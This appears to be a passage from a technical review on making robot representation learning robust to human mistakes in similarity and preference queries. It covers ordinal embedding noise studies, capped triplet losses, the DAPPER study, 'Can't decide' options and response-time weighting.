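Bobu and colleagues' simulated teacher made no mistakes in its similarity answers. Their study with people included natural mistakes, but they didn't measure or vary the error rate. The controlled tests of wrong triplet answers come from research on ordinal embedding, which builds maps from comparisons of distance.

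In *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019) compared ten ordinal embedding methods under two kinds of noise. They imitated slips by flipping answers at random, and mistakes on near-ties by adding random errors to the distances before comparing them. Every method got worse as either kind of noise increased. With moderate or high noise, simple methods that adjust each item's position directly did better than a neural network trained with the same kind of triplet loss as SIRL.

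That network received arbitrary codes for the items, so it couldn't use resemblance between them. A robot's encoder receives measurements or images, which could help it detect an answer that doesn't fit the others. The simple methods can't place new trajectories, so they aren't an alternative for a robot.

Vankadara and colleagues also found that, on most datasets, no method reconstructed the map better than a random arrangement when it had fewer than half of Jamieson and Nowak's figure of d × n × log n triplets. A designer who can ask only a small number of questions could fall below that threshold by repeating some of them.

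Amid and colleagues found a way to make triplet training much more tolerant of errors. In most earlier methods, the loss from a single triplet can grow without limit, so a few badly violated answers can dominate training. Amid and colleagues replace each loss ℓ with

(1 − (1 + ℓ)^(1 − t)) / (t − 1)

where t is a setting between 1 and 2. The result can never exceed 1/(t − 1). In their noise tests t was 1.7, which caps the loss at about 1.43. An answer with an original loss of 99 then counts only 1.2 times as much as one with a loss of 9.

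In tests on triplets computed from images of handwritten digits and photographs of scenes, reversing even a small share of the triplets made the four older methods worse, while reversing up to 15% barely affected the capped method. The capped method also had a lower nearest-neighbour error on people's judgements of musical artists, at 0.52 compared with 0.63 for an older method.

A designer could apply the same cap to SIRL's loss, but an answer that exposes a spurious feature also has a large loss at first, because the encoder has learned to rely on that feature. If only a few trios separate size from colour, the cap may discount the answers about them as if they were mistakes. Filtering out the worst-fitting preferences has the same drawback.

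*Robust Ordinal Embedding from Contaminated Relative Comparisons* (2018) compares two ways of cleaning up triplets. The traditional method takes a majority vote on each triplet and removes answers that form cycles before building the map. The paper's method identifies outliers while building the map, and it did significantly better on synthetic data across a wide range of error rates. This makes sense because many wrong answers don't form a cycle and can only be spotted by comparing them with the whole map.

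### How different two behaviours must be

Designers can also prevent mistakes by asking easier questions. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) measured how different two behaviours must be before people can reliably choose between them. Five people each answered 105 questions about a simulated four-legged robot. They watched a reference video of the desired posture and said which of two other videos was closer to it, or chose "Can't decide". *DAPPER* treats this as a preference question, but it has the same form as a similarity query with a named reference, so the results are relevant to both.

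Each video's error measures how far the robot's body height and tilt are from the target. Each difference from the target is divided by the full range of that feature, and the sum is divided by √2. A robot that is level but 8 cm too high, on a 40 cm scale, has an error of 0.14. One that is 16 cm too high and tilted by 4 degrees, on a 20-degree scale, has an error of 0.42. The two videos' errors therefore differ by 0.28.

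When the difference was very small, people chose "Can't decide" about 60% of the time. When the difference exceeded 0.4, no one did. When people picked an answer, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and always right when the difference exceeded 0.3.

The largest possible difference between the test videos was about 0.57, so differences had to be large before every participant could always decide. Some answers scored as wrong may not have been mistakes, because participants could weight height and tilt as they liked, while the scoring weighted them equally.

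DAPPER trains a second network on the "Can't decide" answers to predict which comparisons people will find easy. It uses these predictions to choose comparisons, and rewards the robot for behaviour that people can easily tell apart from earlier attempts. In Kadokawa and colleagues' simulations, DAPPER needed about a tenth as many questions as earlier methods. Always choosing the easiest comparisons worked less well than choosing a more varied set.

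The simulated user declined to answer when the difference between the options was below a threshold and otherwise answered correctly, so this test covered near-ties but not wrong answers. Another test used labels from a vision-language model, which made mistakes. With DAPPER's questions, 85% of its labels were correct, compared with 62% for questions chosen in the usual way. The share of undecided questions fell from 47% to 24%, and only the robot trained with DAPPER learned the target posture.

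For similarity queries, the equivalent would be to show trios in which one pair is clearly the most alike, but the designer needs a rough encoder to find them. Bobu and colleagues suggest building the encoder in stages and choosing each new batch of queries with the current version, but they haven't tested this.

A "Can't decide" option needs more care in an odd-one-out question, because it could mean that all three trajectories are alike or that all three are different. The encoder should place them close together in the first case and keep them apart in the second. With a separate button for each case, the designer could tell which one applies.

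### Response times and separate models

The table lists the remedies and who has tested them. A dash means that none of the studies described here tested the remedy for that kind of answer.

| Remedy | Preferences and rankings | Similarity answers and other triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the influence of suspect answers | Rajaram and colleagues, with flipped labels | Amid and colleagues, with reversed triplets, but not on robots |
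| Majority vote | – | *Robust Ordinal Embedding from Contaminated Relative Comparisons*, in simulation |
| Choosing easier questions | Kadokawa and colleagues, in simulation | – |
| "Can't decide" option | Kadokawa and colleagues, with people and in simulation | Kadokawa and colleagues' questions to people had this form, but they didn't train an encoder on the answers |
| Weighting by response time | – | Bobu and colleagues suggest it but didn't test it |
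| Separate models for each person | Barreto and colleagues, with simulated raters | Hebart and colleagues recommend it but didn't test it |

Bobu and colleagues noticed that participants took longer on some trios than others, and suggested using response time as a measure of confidence. A designer could do this by giving slow answers less weight in the training loss. This should help with near-ties, but it could give slips more influence, because careless clicks are often fast. A slow answer may also be more reliable if the participant spent the time replaying a clip. To check whether slow answers are less reliable, a designer could repeat some questions and see whether those answers change more often.

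Modelling each person separately addresses disagreement between people. Hebart and colleagues recommend it because the answers to their repeated questions suggested that these differences are stable. But each model then has less data, which is a problem when each person answers few questions, as in part of Canal and colleagues' colour study.

Designers could compromise by sharing one encoder and learning a small set of weights for each person. With SIRL's six-number embedding, each new user would add six weights instead of a whole network. This approach would suit people who notice the same features but weight them differently.
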